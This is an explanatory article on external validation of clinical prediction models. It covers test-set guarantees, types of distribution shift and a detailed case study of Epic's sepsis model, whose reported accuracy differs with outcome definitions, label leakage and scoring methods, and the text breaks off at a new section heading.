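# What Clinical External Validation Shows About Distribution Shift in Deployed Machine Learning

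## What a held-out test set can and cannot show

A clinical prediction model is an equation or program that takes facts about a patient, such as age, symptoms and blood pressure, and returns the probability that the patient has a disease or will suffer some event later. A typical model, PREDICT, estimates the chance that a woman with early breast cancer will be alive in five years. Some models are short regression equations, and others are neural networks that read X-rays. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, count more than 600 models for the prognosis of covid-19 and more than 300 for cardiovascular disease. Very few reach routine practice, in part because nobody has fairly measured how accurate they are for the patients they would be used on.

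Medical researchers have spent decades measuring how models perform at other hospitals and in later years, and in doing so have developed a vocabulary that other users of machine learning often lack.

### Kinds of validation

Validation means measuring how well a finished model predicts. Internal validation does so with data from the same source as the development data. The simplest method is a held-out test set. The developer sets aside perhaps 30% of the records at random, builds the model on the rest, and scores it on the held-out records. In cross-validation, the developer divides the data into five or ten parts and, for each part, builds a model on the others and tests it on that part. In bootstrapping, the developer draws many new datasets from the original with replacement, rebuilds the model on each, and records how much better each rebuilt model scores on its own sample than on the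 original data. The average of those differences estimates how much the original model's score on its development data is inflated, and the developer subtracts it from that score.

External validation tests an unchanged model on data from a different place, setting or period. Researchers call it temporal validation when the period differs and geographical validation when the place does. Local validation has the narrower purpose of testing the model on data from the particular site that will use it. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues suggest doing this with what others call a silent trial, in which the hospital runs the model on live data without showing clinicians the output.

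Some developers split a single dataset in two and report the model's results on the second half as external validation, a label Collins and colleagues call a misnomer. They also dislike the phrase "validated model", since a study can be called a validation even if it finds that the model did badly.

### Measures of performance

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 hospital patients, 100 later develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An alert flags 80 of those 100 and 90 of the 900 who stay free of sepsis. Its sensitivity, the share of patients with the outcome that it flags, is 80%. Its specificity, the share of patients without the outcome that it does not flag, is 810 out of 900, or 90%. A nurse who answers the alerts cares more about the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that are correct, which is 80 out of 170, or 47%.

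Now suppose only 20 of the 1,000 develop sepsis, with sensitivity and specificity unchanged. The alert catches 16 of them and raises 98 false alarms, so the PPV drops to 14%.

All of these figures depend on the threshold at which the model raises an alert, but the AUROC does not. It is the probability that the model scores a random case with the outcome above a random case without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If two patients with sepsis score 0.9 and 0.4, and three without it score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the model orders five of the six possible pairs correctly, and the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

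The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If every score were halved, it would stay at 0.83, but the predicted risks would be quite different. Calibration measures whether those risks match what happens to patients. Among patients given a 10% risk, about 10 in 100 should have the event. Two models can have similar AUROCs but differ in calibration enough to change many treatment decisions. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes an external validation of two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk on 2 million patients in the United Kingdom. The AUROCs were nearly equal, at 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for the Framingham model, but Framingham overestimated risk. At the usual treatment threshold of 20%, it would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, compared with 110 for QRISK2.

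### What the test guarantees

Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, describes splitting data into a training part and a test part as the one simple trick on which machine learning turns. A theorem stands behind the trick. Suppose a model is finished and has true accuracy A on some population, meaning the share of all its cases that the model would get right. A tester draws n cases independently from that population and measures accuracy Â. Each case counts as 1 or 0, so Â is an average of independent bounded quantities, and Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such an average strays from its expected value:

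P(|Â − A| ≥ ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²)

Set the right-hand side equal to δ, the chance of error that the tester will tolerate, and solve for ε:

ε = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

With probability at least 1 − δ, accuracy measured on n test cases lies within ε = √(ln(2/δ) / 2n) of true accuracy. For 10,000 cases and δ = 0.05, ε is about 0.0136, or 1.4 percentage points. The formula doesn't depend on the model, so it holds equally for a regression with four predictors and a neural network that nobody can interpret.

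Halving the margin takes four times as many cases, and a margin of ±1 point needs about 18,400. (The textbook chapter *Generalization in Classification* gives roughly 15,000, because its version of the inequality bounds the error in one direction only.) For sensitivity, n is the number of patients who have the outcome. If 1% of 10,000 patients have it, the sensitivity figure is based on only 100 people, and its margin is ±13.6 points.

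The theorem, as stated in *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), requires the test cases to be independent draws from one distribution and independent of the training data.

Medical data can easily violate this independence. One of the X-ray collections used in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) holds 112,120 images from 30,805 patients. Splitting such a collection at random by image puts X-rays of the same patient in both the training and test sets, so the model can score higher by using features of patients it was trained on. Splitting by patient avoids this.

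Repeated use of the test set does subtler damage. If a developer fixes k models in advance and tests them all, the guarantee survives in a weaker form, with ln(2k/δ) in place of ln(2/δ):

| Test cases | Margin at 95%, one model | Margin at 95%, 100 models fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±13.6 points | ±20.4 points |
| 1,000 | ±4.3 points | ±6.4 points |
| 10,000 | ±1.4 points | ±2.0 points |
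| 50,000 | ±0.6 points | ±0.9 points |

Developers rarely work like that. They look at a test score, adjust the model and test again, so the second model depends on the test data through the first score. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed that this loop can easily overfit the held-out set. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, give a worst-case error on the order of √(k/n) for k rounds of testing on n cases. For 100 rounds on 10,000 cases, that is around 10 points, compared with 2 in the table.

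Severe overfitting to a reused test set seems to be uncommon. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* covers more than a hundred Kaggle competitions, in which entrants checked their progress against one held-out set and a second, used once, decided the final ranking. Comparing the two rankings gave little evidence of substantial overfitting. One reason, according to Mania and colleagues, is that models resemble each other, so testing many of them on the same set causes less overfitting than testing as many unrelated models would. They compared 66 classifiers for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, in pairs. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent.

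It is less clear how far this reassurance applies to medicine. The ImageNet test set has 50,000 images, and since the worst case depends on k/n, a test set of 500 patients reaches the same worst case after a hundredth as many tries. Small samples cause problems even when the test set is not reused. Collins and colleagues drew repeated samples from a trial of 20,207 trauma patients and fitted a model of death within 28 days, whose AUROC on the full data was 0.815. When they split samples of 200 into 140 patients for development and 60 for testing, the held-out AUROC varied widely from one sample to the next. It was also too low on average, because 140 patients were too few to build a good model. They advise developers to build the model on all the data and estimate its performance by bootstrapping. They see no advantage in a random split, even when the dataset is large. They accept one when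 rebuilding the model hundreds of times would take too much computation, but then they want both parts to be very large. They also warn that a developer can keep drawing random splits until the result looks good, and readers will see only the last.

Even if the developer does everything properly, collecting a large test set, splitting the data by patient and using the test set only once, the guarantee applies only to the distribution the test cases were sampled from. If the cases came from one hospital in 2019, then A is the model's accuracy on that hospital's patients in 2019. The theorem gives no bound on the model's accuracy at another hospital.

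### Four ways the data can change

Let X stand for a patient's inputs and Y for the outcome. The data at a hospital follow a joint distribution P(X, Y), the frequency with which each combination turns up, and it splits into two factors:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X)

P(X) describes which patients come in for care. P(Y|X), which the model tries to estimate, is how often patients with given inputs have the outcome. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator* defines distribution shift, which much of the literature calls dataset shift, as a difference in the joint distribution between training and test data, whether across sites or over time.

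A change in inputs is a change in P(X). When covid-19 arrived in 2020, hospitals cancelled elective surgery, and the patients who remained were sicker on average. A widely used sepsis model from Epic Systems, which makes electronic health record software, began to flag a larger share of them. The researchers who counted the alerts thought the cancelled operations and sicker patients could explain the increase (Healthcare IT News, *Epic-generated sepsis alerts increased during COVID-19, study shows*). If nothing else changes, a model that has P(Y|X) right stays right for each patient. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) adds a condition, which is that the development data must have covered the kind of patient who now arrives. A model built on adults and used on children doesn't meet it. Even when the condition is met, the overall score can change, because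 the new mix of patients may include more hard cases.

Finlayson and colleagues use the same episode as an example of a change in the relation between inputs and outcome, P(Y|X). One of them chaired the committee that governs clinical AI at the University of Michigan Hospital, and they report that the hospital switched the Epic model off in April 2020 because of spurious alerts. In their account, the pandemic had changed the link between fever and bacterial sepsis, because a fever that once suggested a bacterial infection could now easily be caused by a virus. A rise in alerts alone can't show whether the inputs or the relation changed, but outcomes could. If the additional patients flagged developed sepsis about as often as the model predicted, the inputs had changed, and if they developed it much less often, the relation had. The relation can also change slowly. In their *Supplement to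 “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues cite a cardiovascular model whose predicted risks became miscalibrated over the years, most plausibly because more patients were taking statins.

Prevalence, P(Y), is the overall frequency of the outcome. It does not appear in the factorisation above, but it does in the alternative, P(Y) · P(X|Y). When only prevalence changes, the proportions of sick and healthy patients shift, but each group looks the same as before, so P(X|Y) stays the same. By Bayes' rule, each patient's odds of disease are then multiplied by the new prevalence odds divided by the old, which changes P(Y|X) for everyone. Finlayson and colleagues give as their hospital example the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues, which drew 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than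 at others.

A change in prevalence alone can alter some performance measures and leave others unchanged. *Automated abnormality classification of chest radiographs using deep convolutional neural networks* reports a held-out test in which about two thirds of the films were abnormal. The AUROC was 0.949, sensitivity 87%, specificity 90% and PPV 94%. If the model were used in a clinic where 5% of films are abnormal and nothing else changed, AUROC, sensitivity and specificity would stay the same, but the PPV would fall to 31%. If the model was well calibrated on the test set, a film it gave an 80% chance of abnormality would have about a 10% chance in the clinic. Accuracy would rise from 88% to 90%, although a program that called every film normal would reach 95%. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) notes that accuracy is nonetheless among the most frequently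 used scores in comparative work on medical images.

Finally, a hospital can change how it measures things while the patients stay the same. One model predicted deaths in intensive care from laboratory tests and vital signs, and its performance dropped suddenly when the data management software changed from CareVue to MetaVision. According to Finlayson and colleagues, the new software recorded identical measurements in subtly different ways. Outcome definitions can change too. When American insurers and hospitals switched from the ninth to the tenth edition of the International Classification of Diseases, the standard list of diagnosis codes, one in six diagnostic categories immediately changed in frequency by more than 20%. The new definitions caused these changes, but in the data they look just like changes in prevalence. Similarly, a change in how inputs are recorded appears in the formula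 as a change in P(X), in P(Y|X) or in both.

The kinds of distribution shift are therefore harder to separate in practice than in the algebra. Older definitions isolate each kind by requiring some other part of the distribution to stay fixed. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* drops that requirement because it conjectures that the sources of shift occur together more often than not. One of its examples is a model for deep vein thrombosis that was built on hospital referrals and then tested in general practice. Prevalence differed, but sensitivity and specificity also fell, which a change in prevalence alone cannot cause. The patients whom general practitioners refer to hospital are a selected group. This matters in practice because, as *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) notes, the simple corrections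 that developers apply for a change in prevalence assume that no other shift is present.

### Why a random split cannot reveal any of this

Each kind of shift is a difference between two distributions, but a random split draws both the training and test sets from the same one. Patients are assigned without regard to their inputs, outcome, year of admission or scanner, so both sets follow the same P(X, Y) and differ only by chance. For this reason, Collins and colleagues object to calling them independent datasets, even when no patient appears in both.

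Chance alone can produce visible differences in a model's performance between test sets. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* includes a simulation in which a model was trained on 10,000 artificial patients and tested on 1,000 datasets from the same source. Although there was no shift, the model's errors on these datasets formed a bell curve around their mean. A lower score on one new dataset is therefore weak evidence of shift until someone compares the drop with the variation expected by chance for a sample of that size.

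In the software example, where a hospital switched systems halfway through its records, a random split puts old and new entries into both parts in equal proportion. The model is then trained and tested on the same mixture, so the test doesn't show how a model built before the switch would have performed after it. Training on records from before the switch and testing on later ones would show this. The held-out cases also share whatever is peculiar to the hospital throughout, such as its scanners or its habits of ordering tests. If the model relies on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the outcome there for reasons that don't hold elsewhere, the held-out cases contain the shortcut too, and it raises the model's test score.

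Calibration is the clearest example of what a held-out test set cannot show. Van Calster and colleagues call comparing average predicted risk with the overall event rate irrelevant at internal validation, because the two will match when the model has learned its average from the same patients. At external validation, they often differ.

Collins and colleagues argue that an immediate external validation may not be needed when the development data are large and represent the intended patients well, and the internal validation is sound. But a held-out test cannot establish that the data represent those patients. That takes knowledge of the site where the model will run. Castro and colleagues observe that once a model is in use, new cases come without confirmed diagnoses, so a fall in performance can be difficult or impossible to measure.

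## Checking a developer's reported accuracy

A hospital considering a prediction model usually starts with only the developer's accuracy figure. Epic Systems reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for version 1 of its sepsis model. Researchers at the University of Michigan then measured 0.63 at their own hospital. Distribution shift may explain part of the gap. But the two groups also used different criteria for which patients had sepsis and when it began, and at Michigan the choice of which scores to count can change the AUROC by more than the whole gap.

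Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection injures its own organs. Early antibiotics and fluids save lives, but the symptoms are vague. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that doctors can be certain of sepsis afterwards, but often not while it is happening. Anyone testing a sepsis model therefore needs an outcome definition, which is a rule for deciding from the records who had sepsis and when it began. Several definitions are in use, and they identify different patients.

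Epic's model is a penalised logistic regression, a weighted sum of patient data with the weights kept small during fitting to limit overfitting. It gives each inpatient a score from 0 to 100 several times an hour. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reports that Epic built the model on records from three health systems for 2013 to 2015. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that the data covered 405,000 patient encounters.

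The range of 0.76 to 0.83 is less informative than it looks. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, note that Epic gave only a 95% confidence interval from three sites, with no central estimate. If those sites are the three health systems that supplied the development data, the interval comes from internal validation. Only institutions with access to Epic's customer site can read the document that contains it. HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021) reports that the Michigan team objected to reporting results in confidential documents without peer review.

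### What the Michigan team measured

Andrew Wong, Singh and colleagues published their external validation in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in June 2021. It covered 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients at Michigan Medicine, the university's health system, between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them (7%). In its press release, the university described the AUROC of 0.63 as sorting patients correctly 63% of the time, which readers could easily mistake for accuracy.

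At the hospital's alert threshold, a score of 6, the model raised alerts on 18% of all hospitalisations but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis, a sensitivity of 33%. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute gives the same count of missed cases in its summary. The model's positive predictive value was 12%, so clinicians would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

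The team also measured how often the model's alerts would have given clinicians new information. It flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, 7% of all sepsis cases. Epic cited the same number in its defence, saying in a statement quoted by Jercich that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. Both interpretations are fair. But the model generated alerts in 18% of hospitalisations, so there was one such patient for roughly every 38 hospitalisations with an alert. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the burden of the alerts in the other 37.

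Epic's main objection was that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, which suits a rapid response team that wants to flag many patients, and that attending physicians and nurses would need a higher one. It also told MedCity News (2021) that the study had left out the fine-tuning a hospital must do before using the model. The study's threshold of 6 was within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic recommended. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed more cases, and the model was already missing two thirds of them. The choice of threshold also does not affect the AUROC, which was 0.63.

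### Why the two figures differ

Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, and that the two groups differed over the definition and timing of sepsis. His account and later work give several possible reasons for the gap.

One possible explanation is that Epic counted a hospitalisation as sepsis if the hospital had given it a billing code for sepsis, whereas the Michigan team used criteria close to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Hospitals and departments bill differently. They are also unlikely to bill for sepsis that no clinician noticed, and if the model misses the same patient, the miss counts as a correct negative. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this explanation. It cites a validation of version 1 by Cull and colleagues, which defined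 sepsis by diagnosis codes and found an AUROC of 0.83, the top of Epic's range. But it also cites an emergency department where version 1 reached 0.77 under Sepsis-3, a clinical definition, so a result within Epic's range evidently doesn't require billing codes.

Timing may also explain the difference. Epic dated the onset of sepsis from the clinician's response, such as an order for antibiotics or laboratory work. Singh complained that Epic had in essence modelled the sepsis that clinicians recognise, at the time they recognise it. A score that rises after a doctor has ordered antibiotics comes too late to help, but it raises the AUROC if the evaluator counts it. Accounts differ on how strictly the Michigan team excluded such scores. According to the press release, the team removed scores that came after a clinician had intervened. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of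 Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), which Singh co-wrote, describes the cut-off as the onset of sepsis, which usually comes later than the first sign of treatment.

The model's inputs make the timing problem worse. Epic's director of nursing told Healthcare IT News, in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, that the model has about 50 variables, including medication orders. Kamran and colleagues name antibiotics as one of the predictors. An antibiotic order often means that a doctor already suspects an infection, so a model that uses the order as an input can return that suspicion as a prediction. Researchers call this label leakage. External validation can expose a shortcut, which tends to fail at a new hospital, but it can miss this kind of leak. Doctors everywhere order antibiotics for suspected sepsis, so the model can score well at every site without giving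 doctors any new information.

Finally, sepsis may have been harder to predict in Michigan's patients. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine other hospitals, in which version 1 did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common.

### Changing only the cut-off

Kamran and colleagues have come closest to isolating one of these causes. They studied 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine from October 2018 to December 2020, 3,766 of them with sepsis. They kept the hospital, the model and the outcome definition fixed, and varied only the point after which they stopped counting scores. For each hospitalisation they used the highest score before that point.

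| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity at threshold 6 | PPV at threshold 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The top row is better than Epic's reported range, and the bottom row is slightly worse than chance. Both rows come from the same hospital and period, so distribution shift does not explain the difference. The middle row nearly reproduces the result of Wong, Singh and colleagues, as expected, since the place, the model and the type of cut-off were the same.

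"Any sign of treatment" meant an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, which doctors use to look for sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors ordered at least one of these before the patient met the formal criteria. When the researchers used each order separately as the cut-off, the AUROC fell to 0.53 for blood cultures but only to 0.61 for fluids. Doctors tend to order a blood culture when they strongly suspect sepsis, so one would expect this pattern if much of the model's success came after that suspicion had formed. Jenna Wiens, who led the work, suggests in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) that the data encode clinicians' suspicion, perhaps unintentionally.

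Leakage may not explain the whole fall from 0.62 to 0.47, because an earlier cut-off also leaves the model with less information. At the first sign of treatment the record held a median of 22 clinical orders, compared with 79 when the patient met the criteria. To allow for this, the researchers built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits. It didn't use orders, so it could not rely on doctors' treatment decisions, but it still fell from 0.60 to 0.51, a loss of 0.09 compared with 0.15 for Epic's model. On that comparison, perhaps 0.06 of the Epic model's loss comes from reliance on clinicians' actions, and the rest from the difficulty of predicting earlier. Some of the loss may also be arithmetic, because a patient with sepsis whose scores stop at the first blood culture has fewer scores to take a maximum from than a patient without sepsis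 whose scores run to discharge.

Epic responded to this study by saying that other organisations had examined the same model in clinical settings, with different workflows, and had published positive effects on patients (Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*). Better outcomes would matter more to a hospital than any AUROC, but there is little evidence for them. Dutta and colleagues know of only one study suggesting that the model improved outcomes, the one by Cull and colleagues, in which the odds of dying of sepsis in hospital were 44% lower after the alerts began. That study compared patients from before and after the alerts began, and used billing codes to identify those with sepsis. If staff became more aware of sepsis and coded milder cases, the death rate among coded patients would have fallen even if no more patients survived.

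No one seems to have separated all the causes of the original gap. Kamran and colleagues show that timing alone could produce a difference of that size, but not that it did. The direct test would be to evaluate one hospital's version 1 scores by both Epic's rules and Michigan's, then change the rules one at a time. Company documents seen by STAT for *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* indicate that with version 2, Epic adopted a more widely accepted definition of onset, reduced the model's reliance on antibiotic orders, and began advising hospitals to train the model on their own data. Independent results for version 2 have been near or above the developer's range of 0.84 to 0.88. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.82 to 0.92 across four health systems. Because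 Epic made all the changes together, these results can't show which one mattered.

Epic also told Becker's Hospital Review, in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022), that sepsis has no single accepted definition and that Sepsis-3 did not exist when it built version 1. That is a reasonable defence of its original choice of definition, but the resulting figure is still not comparable with anyone else's.

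### Epic's other tools

If developers' reported figures were always too high by the same amount, a buyer could subtract it. The review by Patel and colleagues can be used to check this for one developer, Epic. They searched for external validations of Epic's prediction tools from January 2018 to August 2025 and found 22 studies with more than 2.3 million patients. They pooled the AUROCs for each tool that had at least two studies.

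| What the tool predicts | Studies | Independent AUROC | Epic's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 7 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Sepsis (version 1) | 3 | 0.65 | 0.76 to 0.83 |
| Unplanned readmission | 5 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Death within about a year (End-of-Life Care Index) | 3 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Missed appointments | 2 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Death in intensive care | 1 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Admission from the emergency department | 1 | 0.84 | none listed |

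The gaps between Epic's figures and the independent ones range from almost nothing to 0.15, so no single downward correction would work for all of them. The gaps were small for deterioration and for death in intensive care, although the latter comparison rests on one study at the Mayo Clinic. They were larger for sepsis, end-of-life care and missed appointments.

The independent results need checking too, because some validations tested the tool on patients a hospital would not ordinarily use to judge it. For readmission, the lowest result, 0.51, comes from 467 patients who were receiving intravenous antibiotics outside hospital. Another study covered only cancer patients, and a third took place in Switzerland, where only 5% of patients had an unplanned readmission. The four results from general inpatients at American hospitals, three at Duke and one in Denver, were 0.71, 0.72, 0.72 and 0.76.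 Epic's 0.73 falls in the middle of these. The review counts readmission among the tools that fell short of Epic's range, but the tool may not fall short at an ordinary American hospital.

The end-of-life score shows the same problem, with a different result. Two of its three validations included only cancer patients: 1,283 with metastatic disease at Stanford and 871 in hospital at Northwestern. The AUROCs were 0.73 and 0.71. When nearly everyone is gravely ill, the model has to rank people with similar risks, which is harder than distinguishing healthy people from dying ones. In the third study, of 215,731 people aged 65 or over, the AUROC was 0.82. Comparing that figure with Epic's 0.89 is fairer, and it narrows the gap from 0.13 to 0.07.

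One might expect a study of 215,731 people to swamp one of 871. It doesn't, because of the way random-effects pooling works. Each study gets a weight of

1 / (s² + τ²)

where s is the study's standard error and τ² is the variance of true performance between sites. A large study has a tiny s, but if τ² is much larger than s² for every study, all the weights come out nearly equal. Here the sites differed greatly, so a small study of unusual patients could pull the average about as hard as a very large study of typical ones.

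This affects the sepsis figure too. Its three studies supplied eleven results, nine of them from the nine-hospital study. The other two are from Michigan Medicine, and their dates overlap, so many of the same hospitalisations are probably counted twice. The pool also leaves out the 0.83 that Cull and colleagues found. These problems don't explain the gap between the pooled estimate and Epic's figure. A simple average of the eleven results is 0.65, the same as the pooled estimate, and adding Cull and colleagues' result would raise it only to 0.66.

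Patel and colleagues suggest overfitting, different patients, changes over time and different alert thresholds as reasons for the gaps in general. Different thresholds can't explain a gap in AUROC, though they do explain why hospitals see such different alerts. The review can't separate the other three reasons, because a pooled AUROC combines studies that differed in patients, period and outcome definition.

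### One model, three definitions of sepsis

Dutta and colleagues measured how much the outcome definition alone matters. Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts, trained version 2 of Epic's model on about 250,000 of its own earlier encounters. It then ran the model in a silent trial from March to August 2024, storing scores for 198,494 hospital encounters. The researchers evaluated these scores under three outcome definitions.

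Sepsis-3, the definition used in training, is common in research and requires suspected infection and organ dysfunction. SEP-1, which American hospitals must use to report their quality of care, requires at least two signs of inflammation throughout the body and organ dysfunction. The Adult Sepsis Event, which the CDC designed for surveillance, requires a blood culture, sustained antibiotics and organ dysfunction.

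| Definition | Encounters with sepsis | Median hours from arrival to onset | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | 2,366 (1.2%) | 5.8 | 0.94 | 0.16 |
| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 (2.9%) | 4.1 | 0.89 | 0.24 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 3,881 (2.0%) | 1.7 | 0.85 | 0.11 |

A developer could truthfully report any of these AUROCs. The highest came from a definition the model was not trained on. Nobody tested why, but the onset times suggest one possible reason. The definition determines which scores count as well as which patients have sepsis, because the researchers used each encounter's highest score before onset. A definition that places onset later gives the score more time to rise, and the definitions with later onset times had higher AUROCs.

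The definitions rank differently by AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. This curve plots PPV (which machine learning researchers call precision) against sensitivity (recall) at every possible threshold, and the area under it is roughly the average PPV over all levels of sensitivity. Random scores would give an AUPRC about equal to the prevalence, so a more common outcome has a higher baseline. Sepsis-3 identifies more than twice as many cases as SEP-1. The AUPRC is about 13 times the prevalence for SEP-1, about 8 times for Sepsis-3 and about 6 times for the Adult Sepsis Event, which is the same order as the AUROCs. The raw AUPRC is still useful for planning the workload, because false alarms depend on how rare the outcome is, but it's a poor basis for comparing two models that different teams tested on different outcomes.

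The choice of patients mattered even more than the definition. Of the 198,494 encounters, 68% ended with the patient going home from the emergency department. Almost none of these patients had sepsis, and they are easy to rank below the sick, which raises the AUROC. Among the 43,247 encounters in which the emergency department admitted the patient, the AUROC under Sepsis-3 was 0.75 instead of 0.89. Under the other two definitions it was 0.84 and 0.69. The Michigan studies of version 1 covered only inpatients, so comparing their 0.63 with the 0.89 for version 2 overstates how much the model improved.

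Dutta and colleagues also repeated the test of stopping before treatment. Under Sepsis-3, stopping at the first order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics did not lower the AUROC, but stopping at the first lactate test lowered it to 0.75. They conclude that the model did not get significantly worse before clinicians recognised sepsis. That holds if recognition means ordering cultures or antibiotics, but it is harder to defend if a lactate test also counts as a sign of suspicion, as it did at Michigan.

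### Scoring patients or scoring predictions

A model that produces a score every 15 minutes makes 96 predictions a day for each patient. Most of the figures above use only each patient's highest score from the stay or from the period before onset. Under this patient-level scoring, a patient without sepsis who triggers twenty alerts counts as one false positive. Prediction-level scoring separately compares each score with whether the patient developed sepsis within a set number of hours.

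Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) applied both methods to the same data in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. They used version 2, without local training, on 31,951 hospitalisations at three Tufts Medicine hospitals near Boston, 1,049 of which involved sepsis under the Sepsis-3 definition. For the patient-level figure, they took the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. For the prediction-level figure, they took the highest score of the previous two hours at each hour of the stay, and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight hours.

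The AUROC was 0.86 by patient and 0.62 by prediction. At a threshold of 25, the PPV fell from 14.5% to about 4%, which raised the number of false alerts for every true one from 6 to 24. When the researchers simulated a common hospital setting that mutes further alerts for eight hours after each one, the AUROC fell to 0.53. They think early false alarms in patients who later developed sepsis had muted alerts that would have been timely.

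They give several reasons why the patient-level figure overstates a model's accuracy. The evaluator has to know when sepsis began to choose the eight-hour window, and clinicians at the bedside don't know that. False alarms before the window aren't counted if the patient later develops sepsis. Patients without sepsis also tend to leave quickly, after a median of 4.7 hours compared with 6.8 days for those with it, so the model has little time to raise a false alarm about them.

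Even so, the difference is probably not usually as large as 0.24. Dutta and colleagues got 0.89 by encounter and 0.84 by prediction with an eight-hour horizon, though they had trained the model locally. According to Tuttle and colleagues, the four-system study of version 2 by Wong and colleagues found 0.75 to 0.85 by prediction with a twelve-hour horizon, also much closer to the patient-level figures. The way Tuttle and colleagues averaged may partly explain their larger difference. An AUROC calculated separately for each hour compares only patients at the same point in their stay, so it isn't raised by the fact that both scores and risks are highest soon after arrival. Tuttle and colleagues accept that prediction-level results depend on the choice of window and horizon, and that neither method is definitive.

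For a hospital, the better figure is the one that matches how staff will respond to alerts. In the first Michigan study, clinicians who assessed each flagged patient once would see eight patients for each case of sepsis. Healthcare Innovation reports that the number would rise to 109 if they went back every time the score reached 6, looking for sepsis in the next four hours.

### Questions to put to a reported figure

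A developer that has kept its records can answer most of these questions in a few minutes. They apply equally to the scores that developers report for other kinds of AI, including language models.

- What exactly counted as a case, and who or what decided? If the answer is a billing code or a doctor's diagnosis, ask what happened to the cases that nobody recognised.
- When did the event begin, and which was the last score that counted? The useful cut-off is the moment after which the prediction could no longer change what anyone does.
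- Do any inputs record a human's suspicion of the outcome? Ask for the full list, and for the result when scoring stops before the first such input.
- Which patients did the test include, and how common was the outcome among them? A figure for everyone who came through the door says little about the ward where the alerts will appear.
- Is the figure per patient or per prediction? If it is per prediction, ask for the time horizon, and whether the test muted repeated alerts as the hospital intends to.
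- How many sites does the figure come from, and did any of them supply development data? A narrow confidence interval from one site describes the uncertainty at that site and leaves out the variation between sites.
- What are the sensitivity, the PPV and the number of alerts a day at the threshold we would use? An AUROC cannot answer this, and neither can a PPV from a place where the outcome is more common.
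- Which version of the model does the figure describe, and had anyone trained it on local data? The figure for a locally trained version doesn't carry over to the standard one.
- Can we recalculate your figure on our own records, by your rules? If it comes out close to the developer's, a lower result under the hospital's own rules is mainly a matter of definition. If it comes out much lower, the hospital should look for differences in its patients or its data before it blames the model.

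## How much performance changes at a new site

Even if a hospital understands a developer's figure, it has to guess how the model will perform on its own patients until it runs a test. Its best guide is how other models performed when researchers tested them at new hospitals. Reviews of these tests fairly consistently find that the typical loss in performance is modest, but individual results vary so widely that the average alone is a poor basis for a decision.

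### The average change

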